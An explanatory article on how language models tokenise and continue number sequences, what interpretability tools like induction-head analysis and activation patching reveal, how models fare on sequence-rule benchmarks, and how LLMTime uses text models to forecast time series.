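# How language models continue number sequences and forecast time series, and whether the mechanisms can be inspected

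## What happens when a language model continues a list of numbers?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text contains numbers (in prices, page references, league tables and code), so a model given the start of a list of numbers will continue it. Given "12, 15, 18," a competent model will usually write 21. It can also continue a time series, which records one quantity at regular intervals, such as monthly sales or hourly temperatures. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote time series as strings of digits and produced forecasts by having text-trained models continue the strings.

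Developers don't program language models to continue number sequences or forecast time series. They specify how a model learns, not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field try to find out what a trained network has learned by working out which of its internal parts compute which quantities. Number sequences are a convenient test case because different computations can produce the same correct answer. A model that continues 15, 18 with 21 might have subtracted 15 from 18 and added the difference to 18, or it might have written 21 because multiples of three appear so often in text. Of these two methods, only the subtraction would also work on 412, 431, 450.

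### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and gives the language model their index numbers instead of the characters.

GPT-3's tokeniser used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. This works well for words but splits numbers haphazardly. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. Gruver and colleagues give the example of 42235630, which GPT-3's tokeniser splits into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change where all the splits fall. According to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (Buckley, 2024), recent years and common round numbers such as 10000 had their own tokens, so the model had to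 learn many facts of arithmetic separately for each of them.

Later tokenisers split numbers more consistently. Llama 1 and 2, from Meta, give every digit its own token. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and they split longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Every integer from 0 to 999 is therefore a single token in Llama 3.1, which is why interpretability researchers like it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a key reason for choosing the model. The single-token range is shorter in some older models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that it stops at 361 in GPT-J and at 557 in Pythia-6.9B.

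Models differ in how they split even small numbers into tokens. A table in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that Llama 3 uses one token each for 9 and 10, while Gemma and Qwen use one for 9 and two for 10. Mistral and Phi add a token for a leading space, so they use two for 9 and three for 10.

Spaces slightly complicate the example list too. Llama 3's splitting rule, which Zai and Klampanos (2026) analyze in *Peek2*, attaches a preceding space to a word but never to a number. "12, 15, 18," therefore becomes eight tokens, two of them bare spaces, and the most likely ninth token is another space rather than a number. Without spaces, "12,15,18," is six tokens, and the next token should be the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues write their sequences without spaces and always end them with a comma.

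The trouble starts at 1000:

| Tokeniser | 999 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (single digits) | 9 · 9 · 9 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 |
| Llama 3.1 (threes from the left) | 999 | 100 · 0 |
| Claude 3 (threes from the right) | 999 | 1 · 000 |

Anthropic has not published the Claude 3 tokeniser, so Buckley inferred the bottom row by asking the model to copy "1000" under a tight limit on output tokens and observing the output.

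To continue "997,998,999,", Llama 3.1 has to produce the token "100", which it also uses for one hundred, and then on a second pass produce "0" instead of a comma, which would have ended the number. Until that second choice, 100 and everything from 1000 to 1009 are still possible. The first token therefore drops from 999 to 100 although the number goes up by one. The token "100" can stand for a hundred in 100, a thousand in 1000 or a hundred thousand in 100000, depending on the digits that follow. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, similarly notes that which token contains the tens digit, for example, depends on the length of the whole number. Splitting numbers into tokens from the right avoids this, and Singh and Strouse found that arithmetic errors tend to cluster at the boundaries between tokens.

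### Through the layers to a probability

Each token's index selects a vector, called its embedding, from a learned table. The table has no built-in ordering of numbers by size. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, ask how often 153 would have to occur in training before a model could "know" how it differs from 154. Any information about magnitude in the vectors is there because it helped the model predict text.

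From here on the model keeps one vector per token position, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. In Llama 3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark write the update for position $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Because each layer adds its output to the running sum, a component in layer 20 can use what a component in layer 5 wrote. Many papers call this running sum the residual stream.

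Attention heads move information from one position to another, and nothing else in the network does. A head computes a query vector $q$ from the hidden state at the current position, and a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from each position $t$ up to and including the current one. The fit between query and key sets how much of each value the head takes:

$$w_t = \operatorname{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t w_t v_t$$

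Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, write that queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, and values determine what it takes. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, or 1,024 in all.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. If an attention head has brought information about the 15 to the position of the 18, an MLP layer could in principle compute the difference between the two numbers there.

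After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final comma into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In an invented example, "21" has a logit of 9, "20" has 6, "22" has 5, and every other token scores far lower. The probabilities are proportional to $e^9$, $e^6$ and $e^5$, which gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

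A program outside the network then picks a token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce a comma, then perhaps 24, and so on. When a number spans several tokens, the model's probability of writing it is the product of the probabilities of each token given the text before it. Llama 2, for example, writes 21 with probability $p(\text{"2"}) \times p(\text{"1"} \mid \text{"2"})$, times the probability that a comma comes next and ends the number. Since each output becomes input, a bad draw at the first step affects all later ones. To make forecasts with GPT-3, Gruver and colleagues put spaces between the digits so that each digit is one token. They draw many continuations, for instance 20, take the median at each time step, and use the spread of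 the draws to estimate uncertainty.

The weights stay fixed, so anything the model learns about steps of three exists only in the hidden states for this one prompt. This is in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures it very generally, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

### An induction head, step by step

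The same paper describes induction heads, the best-known mechanism found inside a language model. Given the arbitrary string K Q F T K, a model with induction heads will favour Q as the next token, a prediction it computes in two steps.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity. The hidden state at Q now encodes both Q and the fact that K came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the final K forms a query that matches keys encoding "K came before". The position of Q matches best, so the head's attention concentrates there. The value it retrieves encodes Q, and its output raises the logit of Q. Once the model has written Q, the same two steps produce F.

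This requires at least two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that before the previous-token head has acted, the hidden state at Q contains no trace of K, so a query from the second K has nothing to match. Researchers find induction heads by their behaviour. They feed the model a random string of tokens twice in a row and measure how strongly each head, at each token in the second copy, attends to the token that came next in the first. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the average of that attention weight as an induction score.

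The rule works whatever K and Q are, so it should carry over to numbers that were rare in training. In "4,9,2,7,4,9," it would favour 2, provided that it matches the 9 as well as the comma, since a comma follows every number. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows this, because the match may be on recent tokens as well as the current one. But in "12,15,18," no number occurs twice. A head that copies tokens can't supply 21, which hasn't appeared, so something else has to explain the answer. One candidate is the successor head, an attention head that maps an item to the next one in a familiar order, such as 3 to 4. Another, which Olsson and colleagues propose, is a looser form of induction in which the earlier item need only resemble the current one.

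Their evidence is solid for small models but weaker for large ones. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence was mainly correlational, as they acknowledged. Later work has described other attention heads that could also help explain in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words, whereas ordinary induction heads copy single tokens.

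### Four ways to look inside

Suppose a researcher suspects that, somewhere in the middle layers, the hidden state at the 18 holds the step of the list, 3.

The easiest check is a **probe**, a small model, often plain linear regression, that predicts a quantity from hidden states. The researcher runs thousands of lists through the language model, records the hidden state at the last number of each, fits the regression on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the step can be recovered from the hidden state at that position as a weighted sum. Later layers may still not use it, a limit that Chowdhury and colleagues state before reporting their own probes. Failure is only weak evidence that the step is absent, because it could be present in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A regression with 4,096 inputs can also appear to find information that isn't there, so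 a careful study fits the same probe somewhere the quantity should be absent.

Researchers use **ablation** to test whether a component matters. They set a head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measure how far performance falls. A large fall shows that the model depended on that component for those prompts, but not what the component computed. A small fall is hard to interpret, since another component may do the same job. When Feucht and colleagues ablated token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word, because they copied meaning by a separate route.

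**Activation patching** tests what a hidden state contributes to a model's answer. The researcher uses two prompts, such as a clean one, "12,15,18," (answer 21), and a corrupted one, "12,14,16," (answer 18). The researcher saves the hidden state at the 18 from the clean run, inserts it at the position of the 16 during the corrupted run, and lets the remaining layers finish. Kantamneni and Tegmark score this kind of experiment by how much the patch raises the logit of the clean answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. With number lists, wrong answers can also show which information the later layers use from the patched state. If they use only the last number, they will add the corrupted list's step of 2 to 18 and produce 20. If they use only the step of 3, they will add it to 16 and produce 19. If they use both, the answer will be 21, and if they use neither, it will stay at 18.

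Real results are rarely so clear-cut, partly because information may have moved to other positions before the patched layer. The direction of patching also matters, because putting a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted state into a clean run, as Golgoon and colleagues illustrate, tests whether the model can do without the clean state. Either result applies only to the prompts and positions tested.

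Researchers need a hypothesis before they can use any of these three tools, and a **sparse autoencoder** can supply one. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so examining them one by one reveals little. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a feature and give it a label, such as "number just after a comma". The label is a guess until someone alters the feature and checks the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues list several known faults of the method: some features never activate, some duplicate others, and a second training run from a different random seed can produce a different set.

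### What counts as an inspectable mechanism

An inspectable mechanism is a computation that someone has described and located in the model, and altering it changes the prediction as the description implies. Suppose a sequence ends in 16 and has a step of 2. "The model adds the step to the last number" is only a description. "The hidden state at the last number, after layer 12, holds the step" adds a location (invented for this example), and a probe could support it. The claim describes a mechanism in this sense if patching that hidden state to hold a step of 3 changes the answer from 18 to 19 and leaves the rest of the computation alone.

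This is close to the standard that Kantamneni and Tegmark set for a full explanation, which has to cover both how the model represents a quantity and how later components manipulate it. Induction heads in small attention-only models meet that standard. The description of the rule, the location of the components and the results of altering them all agree, and the rule does not depend on the particular tokens. A mechanism for adding steps may well work on a narrower range of inputs. Testing it only on the integers that Llama 3.1 encodes as single tokens does not show what happens at 1000.

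### Three kinds of forecasting model

Papers on "language models for time series" cover at least three different things, and a mechanism found in one may not exist in the others.

The simplest case is a language model that receives digits as text, as in the walk-through above. The model is trained only on text, and its tokeniser determines how each number is split into tokens.

Other researchers keep the body of a language model and fit new layers for time series around it. The survey *Large Language Models for Time Series* (Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes two examples. GPT4TS turns short stretches of a series into vectors and feeds them to GPT-2, keeping the attention blocks learned from text. Time-LLM re-expresses the series in terms of text prototypes before passing it to a Llama model. Neither model receives the series as digit tokens, so the question of how 1000 is split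 does not arise.

A time-series foundation model trains on many time series and no text, and then forecasts series it has not seen. Chronos, for example, uses the architecture of a language model, but it sorts values into numerical bins and trains on those bins as tokens. Its attention heads may well learn to copy, since copying helps with periodic data, but they cannot have learned anything from English sentences about counting.

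### Measuring a forecast

A forecast needs a baseline for comparison, and two simple ones involve no learning. The last-value baseline predicts that the next value will equal the latest one, so for 12, 15, 18 it predicts 18. The seasonal naive baseline repeats the value from one season earlier, so it predicts that next January's value will equal last January's.

The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, builds a comparison of this sort into the score. It divides the average size of the forecast's errors by the average error that a naive forecast makes on the known history:

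$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t - y_{t-m}\right|}$$

$T$ is the length of the history, $H$ is the number of forecast steps, and $m$ is the length of a season. When $m = 1$, the denominator comes from last-value forecasts.

Suppose a shop has quarterly sales of 20, 30, 40, 30 in its first year, 22, 32, 42, 32 in its second, and 24, 34, 44, 34 in its third. Over the first two years, predicting that each quarter will match the same quarter a year earlier gives an average error of 2, while predicting that it will match the previous quarter gives an average error of about 9.7.

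| Forecast for year three | Average error | MASE, $m=4$ | MASE, $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value: 32, 32, 32, 32 | 6 | 3.00 | 0.62 |
| Seasonal naive: 22, 32, 42, 32 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Some model: 25, 33, 45, 34 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The right-hand column shows why it is worth checking the choice of $m$ before quoting a MASE. With $m = 1$, even a flat line at 32 scores well below 1, although its errors are three times those of the seasonal baseline. When a series changes little from one step to the next, the last-value forecast also has small errors, so a language model that had learned only to repeat the latest number would look like a decent forecaster. If a model's error is low, it therefore makes sense to run both baselines over the same period before searching the model for anything more complex than copying.

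## Which number sequences do language models get right?

Before anyone can mark a continuation right or wrong, someone has to choose the right answer, because the terms alone don't settle it. Take 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would write 10 next, following the rule $a_n = 2n$ with $n$ starting at 0. But the rule

$$a_n = 2n + \frac{c}{120}\,n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$$

gives the same five terms, since one of its factors is zero whenever $n$ is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. At $n=5$ the factors multiply to 120, so the sixth term is $10 + c$. With $c = 7$, the list continues with 17. Belcak, Schenker and colleagues (2022), in *FACT*, a dataset and toolkit for machine learning on integer sequences, point out that some polynomial fits any sixth term at all.

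Their other example is less contrived than the one with 17, which nobody would pick in practice. The obvious continuation of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 is 8, from the Fibonacci rule of adding the last two terms. But the same five numbers also count the possible alkanes (a family of hydrocarbons) with two to six carbon atoms, and the count for seven carbon atoms is 9.

A "correct" continuation therefore depends on a preference for simple rules, and test designers have tried to make that preference exact. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) describes the C-test, a letter-series test that he co-designed in 1998. It admitted a series only if it was "unquestionable", meaning that all the shortest or nearly shortest rules that reproduce the visible terms also give the same next term. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two rules of about equal length continue it differently. "The nth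 letter n times" gives c, while "one a, then every letter twice" gives d. Showing more letters would distinguish the two rules.

*Where Induction Runs Out* (Ganeshan, 2026) examines how many terms are needed to identify a sequence's rule. It describes a program that searches for recurrences, rules that compute each term from earlier ones, and accepts one only if it takes fewer bits to write down than the terms themselves. The Fibonacci recurrence and its two starting values take 22 bits, while the first 34 terms take 759. The program still needs seven terms before it accepts any rule for the Fibonacci numbers or the counting numbers, partly because it requires two more terms than the fit strictly needs. Ganeshan also ran it on 20,000 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of hundreds of thousands of sequences. Of the sequences that matched a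 recurrence over some opening stretch, about 90% matched none over their full length.

When a language model gives the expected rule after five terms, it relies on preferences learned in training as well as on the numbers in the prompt. A five-term test therefore partly measures whether those preferences match the tester's.

### Producing the next term

Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, argued early on that models trained on text can complete patterns unrelated to language. In one of their examples, "5 3 0" becomes "3 5" and "7 6 1" becomes "6 7", so "4 8 5" should become "8 4", because the rule is to swap the first two items and drop the third. They also had models continue values sampled from simple functions such as $a\sin(bi)$, and used this to extend a robot's wiping motion from a demonstration.

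Their main test was ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, which they wrote out as rows of digits. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 solved 85 of 800. When they replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, it still solved 44 on average. On easier transformations of token strings, such as reversing or repeating them, it scored 75% with ordinary tokens and 58% with random ones. Several versions of ARC have since saturated, as Hernández-Orallo notes, but the comparison with random tokens is still informative. The model solved about half as many ARC puzzles without the digits, so it can't have relied only on having seen those digit strings before, though the drop suggests that familiar symbols helped a good deal.

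Memorisation is harder to rule out with famous integer sequences. The string "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8" is so common online that a model can produce the 8 from memory, without adding 3 and 5. Ganeshan tested three language models on sequences grouped by how well the recurrence program had handled them. The models mostly hedged on sequences for which the program had found no rule, contrary to the pre-registered hypothesis that they would make up answers. Their confident errors were concentrated on the easy sequences, where success depended on recognising the sequence rather than working out its rule. Ganeshan concludes that benchmarks built from OEIS measure memorisation to a substantial degree.

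This makes the mechanism behind a correct answer harder to study, but one simple check is to multiply every Fibonacci number by 37. The new sequence begins 0, 37, 37, 74, 111 and obeys the same recurrence, and Ganeshan's program needs seven terms for it, as it does for the original. If a model did much worse on this version, it probably got the original right by recall, although the larger additions could also cause some errors.

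Most OEIS sequences are also much harder to continue than a textbook series. *IntSeqBERT* (2026) presents a specialised model for OEIS sequences that predicts the size, sign and remainders of the next term, then searches for integers that fit. The model got the last term right for 19.09% of 10,000 test sequences, compared with 2.59% for a plain baseline model.

### Naming the rule

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked models to describe the rule behind a number series rather than continue it. The title comes from Francis Bacon's phrase for the human habit of seeing more order in the world than there is. They showed five terms from each of 724 series to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking, and Meta's Llama 3.3. o3, o4-mini and Gemini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

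The orderly series were arithmetic (a constant step), geometric (a constant ratio), or "difference" series, in which the step grows by a constant amount, as in 4, 7, 11, 16, 22. Other sets contained series of each type with one term changed by 1. The last two sets were random, but in one of them every term had to exceed the one before. Apart from the geometric series, the numbers were mostly positive integers up to 100, so the results don't cover large numbers.

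The table gives success rates under two prompts. The original prompt was to "explain the regularity" in one sentence. The second also allowed the model to call the series random if it found no significant regularity.

| Series | Five-model average, original prompt | o3, original prompt | Five-model average, "random" allowed | o3, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
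| Geometric | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Difference | 85.4% | 99.0% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, one term off | 41.7% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 66.7% |
| Geometric, one term off | 34.1% | 55.6% | 44.7% | 69.1% |
| Difference, one term off | 41.8% | 64.0% | 51.8% | 84.0% |
| Random, increasing | 35.4% | 66.0% | 56.4% | 85.0% |
| Random | 26.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 94.0% |

A description counted as a success if it didn't contradict the five terms, even if it wasn't the rule that had generated them or was too imprecise to reproduce them. For the altered and random series, calling the series random also counted. The 26.8% success rate for random series therefore combines the 12.8% of answers that called the series random with the 14% that offered an acceptable rule.

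Some of those rules are quite good. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 described two interleaved progressions, one falling by 27 (86, 59, 32) and the other rising by 24 (24, 48). This rule fits all five numbers and predicts 72 next. The fit is less of a coincidence than it looks, because any two numbers form an arithmetic progression, so only the 32 had to match by chance. But o3 also claimed that the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 is made by reversing the digits of each term and alternately adding and subtracting 29. This works for 74 but fails for the next term, 24.

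The original prompt presupposes a regularity, so the headline result could partly reflect its wording. When a second prompt allowed the answer "random", GPT-4.1 rose from 8% to 83% on random series and Llama 3.3 from 0% to 86%. Only Gemini did not change, staying at 30%. The other four models' apparent tendency to see patterns in noise came mostly from answering the question as asked. This may also be why Ganeshan's models hedged on sequences without a rule, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

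Errors on the series with one altered term are harder to attribute to the prompt's wording. The average for these series stayed between 45% and 54% even under the second prompt. When shown 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 called it an arithmetic progression that adds eight each time, although the last step is seven. That description is wrong however the prompt is worded, because it contradicts a number in the series. It also doesn't show how o3 would continue the series, which someone looking for a mechanism needs to know. o3 might add 8 to 32 and write 40, or follow the unaltered progression and write 41.

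Another weakness is that o3 was both one of the models tested and the only judge. Ishikawa and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 21 descriptions of four series. It chose the same verdict for 17, and disagreed only once about whether a description was acceptable. This agreement is reassuring about the general trend, but the sample is too small to support differences of a few points. They also observe that o3 accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers on random series, and infer that it states patterns it can recognise as false. However, the judging prompt included the rule that had generated the series, so o3 was told that a series was random when judging but not when answering.

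Putting a rule into words may lose information. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and another model on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, and found that repeated self-refinement often did worse than just posing the puzzle. Its proposed explanation is that a verbal rule leaves out small but necessary details, and each revision loses more. This may not carry over to number series, where a rule like "add eight" leaves nothing out, but it is still a reason not to treat a poor description as proof that a model would get the next term wrong.

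### How the preference for rules compares with people's

The number game, an experiment from cognitive psychology, measures these preferences more directly. Participants see a few numbers that belong to an unstated concept and judge whether other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it as well. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, put 255 such sets to OpenAI's o1-mini and compared its answers with published human data. As a yardstick they used a Bayesian model, which weighs every candidate concept $h$ against the examples $X$:

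$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(X \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The prior $P(h)$ is how plausible a concept is before any examples are seen. If the examples are drawn at random from the concept, the likelihood $P(X \mid h)$ is higher for concepts that contain fewer numbers, as long as they include all the examples. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so for the examples 2 and 8 the likelihood is $(1/50)^2$ for "even numbers" and $(1/6)^2$ for "powers of two", which is about 69 times as high.

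Given a single number such as 15, people extended the concept both to its neighbours and to numbers that shared a rule with it, such as multiples of 5. The language model mostly kept to the number it was given. A version of the Bayesian model that ignores the prior and picks the concept with the highest likelihood does the same, because "only 15" has a likelihood of 1, the maximum. This version also fitted o1-mini best overall, with a divergence of 0.42 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, but fitted people badly, at 0.66. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the standard Bayesian model as people were. It also favoured mathematical rules over ranges of similar numbers more than people did, with a fitted rule preference of 1.0 against their 0.9.

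The task uses unordered sets, so it provides little direct evidence about how models continue a list. Not generalising from one number is also arguably just caution. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama 3 model showed less systematic patterns than o1-mini. Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer models.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

In Ishikawa's results, the three reasoning models did far better on difference series with one wrong term. Under the original prompt, they scored between 64% and 70%, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 scored 4% and 7%. Intermediate steps make it possible to check a candidate rule against each term in turn.

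Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found the opposite in another setting. They showed eight models transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that followed a mixture of ordinary and invented rules, and asked for the rules. Most models recovered more than 90% of the ordinary ones. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached 55–65%, while the reasoning models stayed below 25%. The most common fault in the written reasoning was "math overuse", such as doing arithmetic on card suits or chess pieces, which accounted for 40–61% of the classified failures, depending on the game and model.

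This result may well not apply to number sequences, because the main fault was using arithmetic on card suits, and arithmetic would often help with sequences such as 4, 7, 11, 16, 22. The comparison between models is also uneven. Two of the four reasoning models had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o, one of the non-reasoning models, also judged the answers.

Jin and colleagues support their result with a theory in which each reasoning step reduces the existing error by some fraction and adds fresh noise, and they derive an ideal number of steps beyond which the error grows. But if every step removes the same fraction and adds the same amount of noise, the expected squared error moves towards a fixed level without ever reversing direction. For the error to fall and then grow, later steps must be worse than earlier ones or carry more weight, which is plausible but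 has to be shown. In their follow-up experiments, templates, worked examples and a limit on length raised the reasoning models above the non-reasoning ones in most games, which suggests that the problem is badly organised reasoning. The published version, *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has a milder subtitle in which reasoning only "sometimes" hurts more than it helps.

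### Writing a program for the sequence

A program that generates a sequence is the most demanding kind of answer, because it determines every later term. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,000 OEIS sequences, half labeled "easy" by OEIS and half "hard". The prompt contains the sequence's name and comments but none of its terms, so the model doesn't have to discover the rule. It has to write Python code that computes the terms within a time limit. Code that stores the terms in a lookup table scores zero. GPT-4o screened the programs for such tables and agreed with a human checker 95% of the time.

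o3 did best in the results, which the team has since extended to models from 2025. With a four-second limit, its programs were perfect on 68.4% of the recent easy sequences but only 4.4% of the recent hard ones. Many of the failures are unrelated to recognizing patterns. Some hard sequences list Ramsey numbers, which even mathematicians can barely compute. On one easier sequence about primes, Llama 405B wrote a sensible program that ran out of time, while o3's program, which stored the primes it had already found, finished. The later tables put GPT-5 at 56.8% on easy sequences and the supposedly stronger GPT-5 Pro at 32.8%, which is hard to interpret as a ranking of mathematical ability.

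Models also seem to do better on familiar sequences. GPT-3.5 was perfect on 30% of the oldest easy sequences in OEIS but only 14% of the recent ones, while o3 was perfect on 74.6% and 68.4%. Memorisation is probably only part of the explanation, because the oldest sequences may also be easier.

Models in 2026 can do much more when they are given a definition. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that language models with a few basic tools settled 147 of 492 open conjectures from OEIS, writing the proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. Proving a statement about a known sequence is also a different skill from guessing the rule behind five terms.

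### Where the limit lies in 2026

The scores for naming rules, for the number game and for writing programs belong to models of 2025 or earlier, and nobody should read them as the current limit. The closest thing to a current measurement is Hernández-Orallo's new test of October 2026, which gave sequence problems to twelve language models, among them one labelled GPT5Sol, the strongest. It defines the difficulty of a problem without reference to how well people or current models do on it:

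$$Kt = \min_p \left\{\text{cost}(p) + \log_2 \text{steps}(p)\right\}$$

Here $p$ is any prompt that makes a small reference model produce the right continuation from the visible terms. Its length is the number of bits needed to encode it given those terms, so a phrase to which the reference model assigns a high probability takes few bits. The other part counts the tokens the reference model processes to produce the continuation. After 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the reference model continues with 11 and 13 without a prompt, so the prompt length is zero. Each additional bit of $Kt$ doubles the work of searching for the answer.

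Performance fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Even for GPT5Sol, the method could produce and verify problems too hard for the model within a window of about 190 bits. Many of the problems combine recalled facts with transformations, and one of the paper's examples lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. We therefore can't infer from the 190-bit window what kind of number sequence GPT5Sol would fail to continue.

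## How well do language models forecast real time series?

Tomorrow's electricity demand can't be worked out from past demand the way 21 can be worked out from 12, 15, 18, because it depends on the weather, holidays and other things that past demand reflects only indirectly. A useful forecast therefore gives a range of plausible values as well as a best guess. A language model can in principle provide both, because it assigns a probability to every string of digits it might write next. LLMTime, the method Gruver and colleagues published in 2023, uses those probabilities to forecast a series without further training.

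### LLMTime, step by step

Suppose a series records a city's daily electricity demand in megawatts, and 90% of the values are below 800. LLMTime divides every value by 800, keeps a fixed number of decimals (two here), and drops the decimal point, which is redundant when the number of decimals is fixed. For GPT-3, it also puts spaces between the digits and commas between the values.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
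|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in megawatts | 496 | 640 | 1000 |
| Divided by 800 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Without the decimal point | 62 | 80 | 125 |
| As GPT-3 reads it | 6 2 | 8 0 | 1 2 5 |

The values are divided by 800 rather than by their maximum so that about one daily value in ten has a third digit. The prompt then contains examples of numbers getting longer, and the model can write values higher than any in the history.

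The model continues the string, perhaps with "7 1 ,". Reversing the steps gives 0.71 × 800, or 568 megawatts. The median of 20 such continuations is the point forecast, and the range between their 10th and 90th percentiles should contain the actual value about 80% of the time.

Twenty draws are a rough guide to the uncertainty, and the token probabilities give a finer one. Suppose Thursday's demand turns out to be 500, which is 0.625 after rescaling. The model had given "6" a probability of 0.5, "2" after it 0.4, and a comma after that 0.9. (Without the comma, the number could have gone on to 6 2 5, which means 5,000 megawatts.) The product, 0.18, is the probability of everything from 0.62 up to 0.63, or from 496 to 504 megawatts. LLMTime spreads it evenly over those eight megawatts, which gives a density of 0.0225 per megawatt. With $n$ decimals and a divisor of $a$, the log density at the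 actual value $z$ is

$$\log p(z) = \log P(\text{digits}) + n\log 10 - \log a$$

A forecast scores well if it assigned a high probability density to the value that occurred. A language model predicts a number digit by digit, so its distribution can have almost any shape. For a day that may or may not be a holiday, the distribution can have two separate peaks, which a bell curve can't represent.

Each extra decimal place makes every number longer, so less of the series' history fits in the prompt. In the original experiments, only about 300 observations fitted.

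Gruver and colleagues show with a series on Australian wine that putting spaces between digits helped GPT-3 but hurt LLaMA-2. The spaces kept odd multi-digit tokens from disrupting GPT-3's continuations. LLaMA-2 already splits numbers into digits, so the spaces only make its input longer and less like its training text. A bad forecast may therefore reflect the formatting rather than a failure to learn about sequences.

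### The claims of 2023

Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime on three public collections of time series. With GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B, it had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each. On the collection where they also scored the forecast distributions, it clearly beat several neural networks trained on the series and ARIMA, a classical statistical model that predicts from recent values and errors.

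This was a surprising result for models trained on text, but the comparison somewhat favored them. Most of the series in that collection were short, so neural networks trained from scratch had little to learn from. On the longer series of another collection, LLMTime was the best method for some datasets and the worst for others. Its tuning for GPT-3 also compared up to 32 combinations of scaling and precision on the last part of the known history and kept the best, although the competing methods were tuned too.

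GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to its tokeniser, which they couldn't force to produce an unbroken stream of single digits, and to its training on human feedback, which can distort a model's probabilities. The GPT-4 result doesn't show how much each contributed. But the chat versions of LLaMA-2 were also generally worse than the base versions, which use the same tokeniser, and this gives the human feedback explanation some independent support.

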